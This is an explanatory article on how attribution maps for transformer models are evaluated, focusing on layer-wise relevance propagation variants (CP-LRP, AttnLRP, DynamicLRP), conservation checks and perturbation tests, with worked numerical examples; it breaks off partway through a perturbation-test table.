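# Evaluating attribution maps for transformer models against relevance-propagation references

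## Attribution maps and the need for a reference

An attribution map is a list of scores, one for each part of a model's input, meant to show how much that part contributed to a chosen output. The parts are tokens (words or word fragments) for text and patches (small squares of pixels) for images. Researchers use these maps to debug failures and look for biases, often in transformers, the neural networks behind current chatbots and many image classifiers.

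Suppose a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative reads "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" and gives "positive" a logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) of 2.0. An attribution map for that logit might give "superb" +2.6, "thin" −1.1, "but" +0.4, "acting" +0.2 and the remaining words a total of −0.1 (made-up numbers). *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) defines an attribution map in the same way, as one score per input position, with a sign if the method can distinguish tokens that pushed the prediction up from tokens that pushed it down. The scores here also add up to the logit, which many methods do not guarantee.

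For a photograph of a dog on a lawn, an attribution map for the logit "dog" gives each patch a score, usually displayed as a heatmap over the picture. High scores on the dog's face are reassuring, but high scores on the grass suggest that the model associates lawns with dogs and may fail on a dog indoors. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example, in which a clinician must know whether the model detected a lesion or a scan artefact before acting on a finding. Using a map in these ways assumes that it accurately reflects what the model relied on.

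### What a transformer computes

A transformer turns its input into a sequence of vectors and revises them layer by layer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) lays out the arithmetic for text, where the model first looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding, in a trained table. For images, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut a picture into equal squares, called patches, and multiply the pixels of each patch by a trained matrix to get its embedding. A picture 224 pixels on a side, cut into 16-pixel squares, becomes a sequence of 196 patches, which the model then handles like 196 words. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also add a vector for each patch's position and put an extra learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The classifier works from the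 final state of that token.

Attention is the step in which tokens exchange information. From each token's vector the layer computes three others, a query, a key and a value, with three trained matrices. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a match score. Softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights summing to one, converts a token's match scores into attention weights, and the token receives the average of the value vectors under those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d_k$ the length of a key:

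$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

A layer runs several of these attention heads in parallel. Both matrix products multiply two quantities that each depend on the input, so it is hard to divide credit between them. If a value vector matters only because its attention weight is large, it is unclear how much of the effect to attribute to the value and how much to the query and key that produced the weight.

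After attention comes a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately using two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Both blocks add their output to the vector they received, which is called a residual connection, so the last vector is the sum of the embedding and everything the blocks added. Most current models also normalise before each block. The standard version subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by the standard deviation and rescales with trained weights. Another matrix converts the final vector into logits, one per class or per vocabulary entry, and a last softmax turns those into probabilities. The quantity to explain is usually a logit, but sometimes a probability or the difference between two logits.

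### Families of attribution methods

Here $f(x)$ is the chosen logit and $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$. Gradient times input, the common method that needs the least compute, takes the dot product of $x_i$ and the gradient of $f$ with respect to $x_i$. The gradient describes how the logit responds to a tiny change in the embedding. The method needs one forward and one backward pass. In deep networks the gradient is often noisy, and it can be close to zero for a token that matters when the output has saturated.

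Integrated gradients is an attempt to repair this. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $\tilde{x}$, for instance an all-zero input, to the real input:

$$(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)\int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(\tilde{x} + \alpha (x-\tilde{x})\big)\, d\alpha$$

The scores then add up to $f(x) - f(\tilde{x})$. The price is that somebody has to choose the baseline.

Attention rollout uses no gradients. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) average each layer's attention weights over the heads, average the result with the identity matrix to account for the residual connection, and multiply the matrices across layers. The product estimates how much of each input token has reached a given position, but it leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) points out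 that the map is the same whatever class one wants to explain, so "positive" and "negative" would get identical maps for the film review.

Gradient-weighted rollout removes that defect by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen logit before combining the layers. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023) gives a version in which each layer contributes $I + E_h(A \circ G)$, where $G$ holds the gradients, $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry and $E_h$ averages over heads. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* applies the gradients to relevance scores instead of attention weights and keeps only the positive products, so its maps cannot mark "thin" as evidence against a positive verdict.

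Removal-based methods treat the model as a black box. They delete or mask a token, run the model again and record the change in its output. Doing this for every token of a 1,000-token text takes 1,000 extra runs. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average a token's effect over all the orders in which the tokens could be added one at a time. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit for exact computation at about 20 features, so in practice people estimate the values by sampling. A common concern about removal-based methods is that a text with missing or masked tokens may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

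Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the logit backward through the network to the input tokens. It passes each neuron's share of the logit, called its relevance, to the neurons that fed it, roughly in proportion to what each contributed. The total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer, a requirement called conservation, so that the token scores add up to the logit. LRP needs only one backward pass. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the method was introduced in 2015 for convolutional image networks and that adapting it to transformers required new choices. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and sends relevance only through the values. AttnLRP, introduced in *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), also sends relevance through the weights,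 the softmax, and the queries and keys.

### Why the true contributions are unknown

In a linear model, the output is a weighted sum, so each input contributes its weight times its value. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* that relevance propagation and removing inputs one at a time give exactly the same scores in this case.

This fails even for simple multiplication. Sarpong and Commey work through $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$, where the output is 1. Integrated gradients with baseline $(0,0)$ gives each input one half, while baseline $(1,0)$ gives the first input 0 and the second input 1. Removing either input by setting it to zero takes the output from 1 to 0, so under removal each input gets 1 and the scores add up to twice the output. All three calculations are correct, but they compare the same output with different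 alternatives. Language has many such cases, such as "not bad", where neither word expresses praise on its own.

Anyone with a trained network's weights can compute every intermediate number, but that doesn't determine which rule should compress the computation into one number per token. The rules give different results wherever inputs interact, which in a transformer is nearly everywhere. There is also no specification of which words the model should use, because training set the weights, not an engineer. Researchers have built artificial image datasets in which the relevant parts are known by construction, but Nishankar and colleagues observe that these serve mainly convolutional networks.

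Attribution methods disagree substantially in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. When two rankings conflict, at most one can be right for a given question, and the maps alone do not show which.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A reader shown two conflicting maps will tend to prefer the one that makes sense. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against this. They distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. A heatmap that covers the dog is plausible but unfaithful if the model relied on the lawn. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and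 takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. In that case, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Usefulness does not establish faithfulness either. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats utility, whether an explanation helps users reach their goals, as a separate quality from faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

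Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any method will be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They would rather researchers establish how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. This is sensible, but measuring the degree of faithfulness still requires a reference.

### What researchers compare maps with

The substitutes in use for the missing truth, here called references, fall into four kinds.

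The most common reference is the measured effect of removing tokens. Evaluators either remove tokens in the order the map gives and track the fall in the model's output, or remove them one at a time and correlate the changes in output with the map's scores. You et al. favour single removals, called leave-one-out scores, because they depend only on the model's outputs and not on its internal structure. But removal effects measure how a model responds to an altered input, and that response varies between models. Nishankar et al. found modern vision transformers so robust to masking that the scores from one standard masking test were indistinguishable from noise.

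Annotated evidence comes from people or from the structure of a task. Arras and colleagues use grammar. In a sentence that begins "the key to the cabinets", the verb must agree with "key", so a map for the choice between "is" and "are" should put its weight on that word. For images, the annotation is typically an outline of the object. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes resemblance to human highlights as a common measure of plausibility. It measures faithfulness only if we also assume that the model uses the evidence a person would use. That assumption is safer for grammar than for most tasks, because a model that reliably gets the verb right has to pick up the subject's number somehow.

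Formal requirements can be checked without knowing the correct attributions. Two examples are conservation and implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. A related check is to replace the trained weights with random ones and see whether the map changes, as it should if it depends on what the model learned. Failing these requirements can disqualify a method, but passing them doesn't show that its attributions are correct. For example, dividing the logit equally among all tokens satisfies conservation perfectly.

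The remaining option is to compare a map with another map that one already trusts. Nishankar and colleagues use sampled Shapley values as the trusted map. Abnar and Zuidema used both removal effects and a second map, and their results show how much the choice of reference matters. On a task of predicting whether a verb is singular or plural, the rank correlation of final-layer rollout was 0.71 with the effects of blanking out tokens and 0.54 with input gradients. On a sentiment model, the correlation with input gradients was only 0.13. We cannot tell from this low correlation alone whether rollout fails on sentiment or gradients are a poor standard there.

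### Relevance propagation as competitor and as yardstick

Relevance propagation serves as the reference in some of these comparisons, but it is often one of the methods being evaluated. Achtibat et al. compared AttnLRP with gradient, attention and perturbation methods on several language models and vision transformers, and AttnLRP performed best on their removal tests. You et al. compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP with leave-one-out effects and found that CP-LRP matched them more closely.

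Other papers use LRP to study models, and a single paper may both test it and use it. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), a study of models trained on gene-activity data, first compares attribution methods by masking genes in order of relevance. It uses the same test to pick the best LRP rules for each model, then adopts LRP as its primary method. What it concludes from the maps therefore depends on that masking test. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses AttnLRP to diagnose why language models fail on benchmark questions and checks it against CP-LRP and a plain gradient. The two LRP variants performed about equally well. The gradient was judged worse partly because it put less weight on words stating a constraint, such as "not allowed" and "commas". Under Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction, this is evidence of plausibility, because it assumes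 that the model was attending to the constraint.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for brain-wave recordings, comes close to treating AttnLRP as the reference. AttnLRP gave no interpretable maps for two of the models, so the study turned to gradient times input. It reports that the spatial patterns from gradient times input agree with the AttnLRP maps on the models where LRP was stable. This agreement is not very surprising. Sarpong and Commey note that the basic LRP rule and gradient times input are the same calculation on networks built from simple rectifying units without bias terms. Transformers are not such networks, so the two maps can differ, but the methods are too closely related for one to be an independent check on the other.

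## How relevance propagation computes a map for a transformer

At each layer of the backward pass, a rule sets how much of a neuron's relevance goes to each of its input neurons. When the pass reaches the embeddings, every entry of every token's vector has a relevance value, and a token's score in the map is the sum of these values over its entries.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the method for image classifiers. They defined it by a set of constraints, not by an algorithm. With layer 0 as the input and layer $L$ as the output, the relevance has to satisfy

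$$f(x)=\sum_i R_i^{(L)}=\dots=\sum_i R_i^{(1)}=\sum_i R_i^{(0)}$$

and each neuron has to pass on exactly as much as it received. Bach and colleagues were open about how little this pins down. In their counterexample, a linear classifier's output goes to the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions. The scores add up correctly, but every input gets the same sign as the prediction, so nothing can ever count as evidence against it. The substance is therefore in the rules, and there is no such thing as "the LRP map" of a prediction until someone specifies which rule applies at which layer.

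### Linear layers

Relevance passes backward through a transformer block and reaches the feed-forward part first. The two matrices there are linear layers, as are the ones that produce the queries, keys, values and logits, so the rule for linear layers covers most of the network's weights.

A linear layer computes $z_j=\sum_i z_{ij}+b_j$, where $z_{ij}=x_iw_{ij}$ is what input $i$ contributes to output $j$ and $b_j$ is a bias, a trained constant. The epsilon rule shares out the relevance of each output in proportion to these contributions:

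$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the fraction finite when $z_j$ is close to zero. It also absorbs a little relevance itself.

Suppose an output neuron has relevance 1 and received contributions of +10 and −9, so that $z_j=1$. The epsilon rule sends back 10 and −9. These add up to 1, as they should, but each is about ten times as large as the relevance that came in, and a few layers of this can bury a map in noise. The gamma rule dampens the effect by giving extra weight to contributions that have the same sign as the output. For positive $z_j$ it is

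$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}+\gamma z_{ij}^{+}}{z_j+\gamma\sum_k z_{kj}^{+}}\,R_j$$

where $z^{+}$ is $z$ if positive and zero otherwise. With $\gamma=1$ the two inputs get 1.82 and −0.82. As $\gamma$ grows the scores approach 1 and 0, so the noise disappears and so does the counterevidence. Bach and colleagues had already proposed a relative of this, the alpha-beta rule, which distributes relevance over positive and negative contributions separately, in proportions fixed in advance.

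Achtibat and colleagues use the epsilon rule throughout language models. In vision transformers they switch to the gamma rule for the linear and convolutional layers outside attention, because the epsilon rule produced visibly noisy maps there. They suspect that the discreteness of text contributes to this difference. On their removal test for an image model, the switch more than doubled CP-LRP's score and brought it close to AttnLRP's. Comparing CP-LRP with AttnLRP on images therefore means little unless both use the same rule for linear layers. Achtibat and colleagues also report that $\gamma$ needs tuning for each model and dataset, and this tuning requires a criterion for what makes one map better than another.

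The bias complicates conservation because it adds to $z_j$ without coming from any input. Leaving $\varepsilon$ aside, Bach and colleagues give the total that reaches the inputs as

$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j}=R_j\left(1-\frac{b_j}{z_j}\right)$$

If the inputs contribute 1.5 and the bias 0.5, a quarter of the relevance stays with the bias. If the inputs contribute 3 and the bias is −1, the inputs receive one and a half times the relevance that arrived. Spreading the difference over the inputs restores the total. AttnLRP instead treats the bias as an extra neuron that keeps its share, so its token scores may not add up to the logit even when the code is correct.

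### Activations and residual connections

An activation function such as GELU has one input and one output, so the identity rule passes the relevance through unchanged, $R_i=R_j$. Bach and colleagues point out that the shape of the function therefore has no direct effect on the redistribution. The shape does have an indirect effect, because the neuron's output value determines how large a share of relevance it gets from the layer above.

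The addition in a residual connection is a linear layer whose weights are all one, so each summand gets relevance in proportion to its value. Cancellation between summands can make the scores very large here too. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* gives the example of two summands, $e^a$ and $1-e^a$, which add up to 1. If the sum has relevance 1, the summands get relevance $e^a$ and $1-e^a$, or about 148 and −147 when $a=5$. The total relevance is conserved exactly, but the scores are useless as a measure of importance.

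### Normalisation

Layer normalisation computes

$$y_i=\frac{x_i-\mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x]+\epsilon}}$$

and then applies a trained scale and shift. The $\epsilon$ here is a small constant in the model, typically $10^{-6}$, and has nothing to do with the epsilon rule. An obvious way to handle a nonlinear step like this is to replace it by its tangent at the actual input and then apply the linear rule, which amounts to using gradient times input for that step. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out how much relevance survives:

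$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\mathrm{Var}[x]+\epsilon}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

At a variance of 1, the bracket is about one millionth. Achtibat and colleagues put the loss at 99%, which if anything understates it.

The sum of gradient times input collapses because it measures how the output responds when all the inputs grow in the same proportion, and normalisation is designed to cancel that kind of growth. The individual scores can still be large positive and negative numbers that add up to almost zero, in which case their total no longer reflects the logit.

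Ali and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the denominator in the forward pass and treating it as a fixed number in the backward pass. The remaining steps, subtracting a mean and multiplying by a constant, are linear, so the epsilon rule applies and preserves the total relevance. Achtibat and colleagues later derived the same treatment by expanding the function around zero instead of around the actual input. In either version, the map ignores how an entry that increases the variance shrinks all the others.

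There is some evidence that the approximation improves the maps. On a set of film reviews, Ali and colleagues restored words to an empty text in order of relevance and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. Plain gradient times input scored 0.847. Holding only the attention weights constant raised the score to 0.855, holding only the normalisation scale constant raised it to 0.907, and doing both raised it to 0.908, so normalisation was evidently the bigger problem, at least for this model.

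### Early attempts at attention

The matrix products in attention are harder to handle. Achtibat and colleagues credit Ding and colleagues (2017) with first applying LRP to attention, in work on machine translation. Early variants applied a linear rule to the product $AV$ twice, once with the attention weights held fixed and once with the values held fixed. Each application returns all the incoming relevance, so the total doubles.

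*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* proved that conservation fails here and added a rescaling step to repair it. For a plain matrix product the rescaling comes down to giving half the total to each factor. The paper does not use the resulting relevance as a map, however. It stops at the attention weights and combines their relevance $R$ with the gradient of the logit:

$$\bar A^{(b)}=I+E_h\big(\nabla A^{(b)}\circ R^{(b)}\big)^{+},\qquad C=\bar A^{(1)}\bar A^{(2)}\cdots\bar A^{(B)}$$

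Here $b$ numbers the blocks, $E_h$ averages over heads, and the plus sign discards negative entries. The map is the row of $C$ for the class token. The method thus combines relevance propagation with attention rollout.

In *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) replaced $R$, the LRP half of their earlier hybrid, with the raw attention weights and got nearly the same results. On a vision transformer, removing the most relevant patches first gave an area under the accuracy curve of 17.3, against 17.0 for the hybrid (lower is better). Removing the least relevant first gave 54.6, against 54.2 (higher is better). They concluded that LRP was unnecessary. That is fair for this method, whose results evidently come mostly from gradients and rollout, but it doesn't apply to maps that propagate relevance all the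 way to the input.

Those who continued with LRP had other reasons not to use the hybrid. Achtibat and colleagues object that it cannot show counterevidence, that it leaves out most of the network, and that its scores no longer divide up the output as LRP intends. Arras and colleagues object that the rescaling imposes conservation after the fact. Both groups also cite numerical instability, which Achtibat and colleagues trace to the softmax. The hybrid applies the identity rule there, passing each attention weight's relevance to the match score it was computed from. A match score can be close to zero when its attention weight is not, and the next backward step then produces a very large result because it divides by that score.

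Achtibat and colleagues showed this on Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model. With the identity rule at the softmax and AttnLRP rules everywhere else, relevances ranged from $-10^{15}$ to $10^{15}$. Spreading the softmax's leftover relevance evenly over its inputs, as an earlier variant did, had the same effect. With AttnLRP or CP-LRP, relevances stayed between −4 and 4.

### CP-LRP and AttnLRP

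Ali and colleagues treat attention the way they treat normalisation. With the attention weights held constant in their method, which later papers call CP-LRP, the head's output is an ordinary weighted sum of values, and the linear rule gives

$$R(V_{ip})=\sum_j\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{O_{jp}}\,R(O_{jp})$$

where $A_{ji}$ is the weight that token $j$ puts on token $i$ and $p$ indexes the entries of a value vector. Queries and keys get nothing. Arras and colleagues trace the idea to earlier work on recurrent networks, where a gate multiplies a signal and all the relevance goes to the signal.

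CP-LRP treats each head's attention weights as fixed and propagates relevance only through the values they combine. For example, if the word "capital" in a prompt makes a head attend to "Paris", CP-LRP assigns relevance to "Paris" for the value it supplied. It assigns relevance to "capital" only for what that word's own values contributed, even if the head would have attended elsewhere without it.

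AttnLRP tries to cover this by dividing the relevance of every product equally between its factors. Achtibat and colleagues justify the split with Shapley values. If either factor of $ab$ is zero the product is zero, so the factors play symmetrical roles, and Shapley values with a baseline of zero give each one half. For the product $AV$, leaving out the stabiliser, the rule is

$$R(A_{ji})=\sum_p\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R(O_{jp}),\qquad R(V_{ip})=\sum_j\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R(O_{jp})$$

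The factor of 2 restores conservation, but the argument depends on the baseline. Zero is an awkward baseline for an attention weight because the weights in a row sum to one, so the model cannot set one to zero without changing others.

The relevance of the weights then has to get through the softmax. Writing $x_i$ for a match score and $s_i$ for the resulting weight, AttnLRP uses

$$R(x_i)=x_i\Big(R(s_i)-s_i\sum_jR(s_j)\Big)$$

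This is the tangent approach, which loses nearly all the relevance in normalisation. Achtibat and colleagues accept it here because the softmax treats zeros differently. Normalisation maps a vector of zeros to zeros (leaving aside the trained shift), but when all match scores are zero, the softmax still gives each of $N$ tokens a weight of $1/N$, and the head outputs the plain average of their values. Some of the weights' relevance therefore belongs to no query or key, and AttnLRP assigns it to a constant term that behaves like a bias.

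The constant that absorbs relevance also takes up the error of replacing a curve by its tangent, so the absorbed amount is not simply the share due to even attention. Achtibat and colleagues count this relevance as preserved because Bach and colleagues treated biases as extra neurons, but it is still missing from the sum of the token scores.

### One attention head by hand

In a simple example, an attention head has one-dimensional vectors. The query is 1, and two tokens have keys of 2 and 0 and values of 1 and 3. The match scores are 2 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.881 and 0.119, so the output is $0.881\times1+0.119\times3=1.238$. We set the relevance propagated back to the head equal to this output.

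CP-LRP gives each value its term in the sum, 0.881 and 0.358, and is finished.

AttnLRP first halves these terms. The values get 0.440 and 0.179, and the two attention weights get the same amounts, 0.619 in total. The softmax rule then gives the first match score

$$2\times(0.440-0.881\times0.619)\approx-0.21$$

and gives the second score nothing, because that score is 0. The first score is the product of the query and the first key, so each of those gets half of −0.21.

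| | Gradient times input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First value | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.440 |
| Second value | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.179 |
| Query | −0.420 | 0 | −0.105 |
| First key | −0.420 | 0 | −0.105 |
| Second key | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.398 | 1.238 | 0.409 |
| Missing from 1.238 | 0.840 | 0 | 0.829 |

The negative scores make sense because the match between query and key lowers the output. If both match scores were zero, the head would average the two values and output 2. The first key shifts attention towards the smaller value, which reduces the output to 1.238. CP-LRP cannot show this effect, and it makes the first token about 2.5 times as relevant as the second. AttnLRP adds the key's negative score to the value's positive one, which gives a ratio of about 1.9.

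The drawback is that AttnLRP leaves two thirds of the relevance in the softmax. The tangent's constant terms for the two weights are 0.67 and 0.33, whereas uniform attention would give 0.5 each, so the approximation error is substantial even in this small example. Plain gradient times input loses about as much. Ali and colleagues show that its total is off by twice the covariance between match scores and values under the attention weights. That covariance is −0.42 here, which accounts for the missing 0.84.

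The softmax rule can also assign relevance to different tokens when the head's output is the same. Replacing the keys 2 and 0 with 0 and −2 leaves the head's weights and output unchanged for any query. But the first score is now 0 and gets no relevance, and the −0.21 moves to the second score. The total relevance is unchanged, but it is now assigned to a different token's key.

When one attention weight is close to 1, almost no relevance passes through the softmax. Inside attention this does limited harm, since the values receive their half regardless. At the model's output, the same effect could block the relevance pass entirely, which is why Achtibat and colleagues start from the logit and not the probability. The halving also compounds across layers, so information that moves between tokens in three successive attention layers keeps only an eighth of its relevance along the path through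 the values, whereas under CP-LRP it keeps all of it.

Achtibat and colleagues illustrate the practical difference between AttnLRP and CP-LRP with a passage about Mount Everest and a question about how high an expedition climbed in 1922. AttnLRP assigned the most relevance to the token that held the answer, while CP-LRP assigned a lot to the opening marker and to unrelated words such as "attracts". The AttnLRP map is more plausible, but a model can depend on an opening marker, so the example does not settle which map is more faithful. For standard vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues advise skipping the softmax, as CP-LRP does, if speed matters, because the difference in their tests was minimal.

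### Computing the map with ordinary gradients

One can program these rules layer by layer, but Ali and colleagues noticed a shortcut. Software for training neural networks computes gradients automatically and lets the user detach a quantity, which means treating it as a constant in that computation. If the user detaches the attention weights and the normalisation scale and then computes gradient times input, the result follows the CP-LRP rules for both.

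To see why, suppose that the relevance of each output of a linear layer already equals its value times its gradient, $R_j=z_j\,\partial f/\partial z_j$. Gradient times input for the layer's inputs is then

$$x_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=x_i\sum_j w_{ij}\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}=\sum_j\frac{x_iw_{ij}}{z_j}R_j$$

which is the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon=0$. The code never carries out the division, so it needs no stabiliser. Linear layers can therefore stay as they are, and only the nonlinear steps need rewriting.

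Arras and colleagues supply proofs for each of these and extend the trick to AttnLRP. Square brackets mark a detached quantity:

- An activation $g(z)$ becomes $z\cdot[g(z)/z]$, which reproduces the identity rule.
- A product $ab$ becomes $\tfrac12ab+[\tfrac12ab]$. The value is unchanged but the gradient is halved, so each factor gets half the relevance.
- The softmax needs no change, because AttnLRP's rule for it already is gradient times input.

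According to Arras and colleagues, the 2022 code for CP-LRP did not apply the identity rule to the activation functions in the feed-forward blocks, and the first implementation for a complete transformer came a year later. Scores published as CP-LRP may therefore come from slightly different methods.

Their toolbox, LRPx, implements both variants in this way. They compared the speed of AttnLRP in LRPx and in LXT, the toolbox of Achtibat and colleagues, which then computed every rule explicitly. Over 1,000 sentences and two types of graphics processor, LRPx was 1.83 to 1.98 times as fast on BERT-base, a 110-million-parameter language model, and 1.54 to 1.61 times as fast on Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. LXT's documentation now lists the explicit version separately and describes it as slow. It also warns that LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use.

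Relevance propagation takes little compute. Achtibat and colleagues put it at two forward passes and one backward pass when the program saves memory by recomputing intermediate values, and memory use then grows with the square root of the number of layers.

### Zeroing the biases to check the code

If a detachment is forgotten, the program still returns a map without an error message, and the map may well look reasonable. Checking conservation can catch such mistakes. Ali and colleagues plotted the sum of the input scores against the model's output for many examples, using a sentiment model and a model that classified handwritten digits. The CP-LRP sums lay close to the diagonal, with small deviations that they attributed to biases. For gradient times input on the digits, the sums were almost anticorrelated with the outputs.

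For a stricter check, Arras and colleagues suggest setting every bias in the model to zero, including the shifts in the normalisation layers, and running both passes again. The altered model will probably make poor predictions, but that doesn't matter because the aim is to test the code. With no biases to absorb relevance, the token scores should add up to the altered model's logit, apart from rounding error and the effect of any stabiliser. If they don't, some layer is losing or adding relevance, and comparing the totals layer by layer will locate it. In models that add position vectors to the token embeddings, the sum has to include the relevance of both.

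The check is exact for CP-LRP, but AttnLRP needs a correction because the softmax still absorbs relevance when every trained bias is zero. In the worked head, which has no biases, the scores add up to 0.409 and reach 1.238 only when the absorbed 0.829 is included. A tester would have to record the absorbed relevance at every softmax and add it back.

The check detects lost relevance but not relevance that is divided wrongly. When attention weights are multiplied by values, a program loses no relevance at that step if it assigns all of it to the weights, or if it follows CP-LRP and assigns all of it to the values.

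### Rules for operations instead of layers

Toolboxes such as LXT need new code for each model family, because designers keep combining basic operations into new kinds of layer. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) propose attaching the rules to the basic operations instead. Their program, DynamicLRP, works on the computation graph, the record of additions, multiplications and other operations that the software keeps to compute gradients. It needs no new code for a model whose operations all have rules.

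The graph stores only what the gradients require. The gradient of $a+b$ is 1 for both summands, whatever their values, so the software does not save $a$ and $b$, but relevance propagation needs them to divide the relevance between the two. When DynamicLRP reaches such an addition, it creates a placeholder, which Lee and Millan Arias call a promise, and continues down the graph until it finds an operation that did save its values. It recomputes the missing summands from those values, divides the waiting relevance between them and sends it along the path it has already explored. Residual connections can produce a deadlock, in which a promise waits for an operation that is itself waiting for the promise. The program then departs from its normal order to resolve it. The running time still grows no faster with the size of the graph than that of an ordinary backward pass.

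Unlike the proportional rule, the rule they describe for additions splits relevance according to the summands' absolute values, so $a$ gets the fraction $|a|/(|a|+|b|)$. In the earlier example of 148 and −147, each summand gets about half, so relevance no longer explodes. But a summand that lowered the result now gets positive relevance, the defect Bach and colleagues warned about in their counterexample.

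DynamicLRP has rules for 47 types of operation, which covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in the graphs of 15 models. These included language and vision transformers, the speech recogniser Whisper, and Mamba, a language model that does not use attention. Only two types of operation lacked a rule. This coverage shows that the program can process these models, but not that its maps are good. Lee and Millan Arias tested the quality of the maps on four of the models.

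For the two image models, they masked parts of each image from least to most relevant, then in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two resulting curves, where a larger area is better. On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46. DynamicLRP was faster, at 9.7 images per second against 6.0, but used 1.6 gigabytes of memory against 0.96. On VGG16, a convolutional network, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 against 1.69 for Zennit, an established LRP toolbox, but was slower. The paper's text and table captions pair the two image collections with the models differently, so these figures are hard to compare with anyone else's. For the vision transformer, they also used the gamma rule and skipped the softmax, so the tie with AttnLRP is evidence that DynamicLRP's machinery works, but not that AttnLRP's softmax rule does.

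The other two models answer questions about a passage. The highest-scoring token fell inside the annotated answer in 93.7% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 95.1% for Flan-T5-large. Lee and Millan Arias did not run any other attribution method on these two models. They compare their result with the 94% that Achtibat and colleagues reported for a larger version of Flan-T5, so one cannot tell from these figures which program produces better maps.

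## Removing tokens in order of relevance

If an attribution map ranks the tokens correctly, removing the top-ranked ones should quickly ruin the prediction, and removing the bottom-ranked ones should do little harm. The perturbation test checks both. Much of the evidence that one relevance-propagation variant is more faithful than another comes from this test, which Achtibat and colleagues credit to Samek and colleagues (2017). It has four steps:

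1. Compute the map for the chosen output and sort the tokens by score.
2. Replace the highest-scoring token with a neutral stand-in, such as a vector of zeros, and record the model's output. Replace the next token as well, and continue until no original token is left.
3. Restore the full input and repeat the process in the opposite order, starting with the lowest score.
4. Plot the output against the number of tokens removed. This gives two perturbation curves, and the area between them is the map's score.

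The ranking comes from the intact input and stays fixed while tokens disappear. With $x^{(k)}$ for the input after $k$ of its $N$ tokens have gone, the area under one curve is the average output along it, and the score is the difference:

$$A=\frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{k=0}^{N} f\big(x^{(k)}\big),\qquad \Delta A=A_{\text{least first}}-A_{\text{most first}}$$

A higher $\Delta A$ is better. Some researchers start with an empty input and restore tokens, most relevant first, as Ali and colleagues did with film reviews. This produces the same partial inputs as removing the least relevant tokens first, in reverse order, so the area is the same.

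### A four-token example

Suppose a sentiment model gives "positive" a logit of 2.0 for the input "Thin plot, superb acting". A map scores "superb" +2.2, "acting" +0.3, "plot" −0.1 and "thin" −0.8. The outputs below are invented.

| Tokens removed | Left, most relevant first | Logit | Left, least relevant first | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | thin, plot, superb, acting | 2.0 | thin, plot, superb, acting | 2.0 |
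| 1 | thin, plot, acting | −0.6 | plot, superb, acting | 2.8 |
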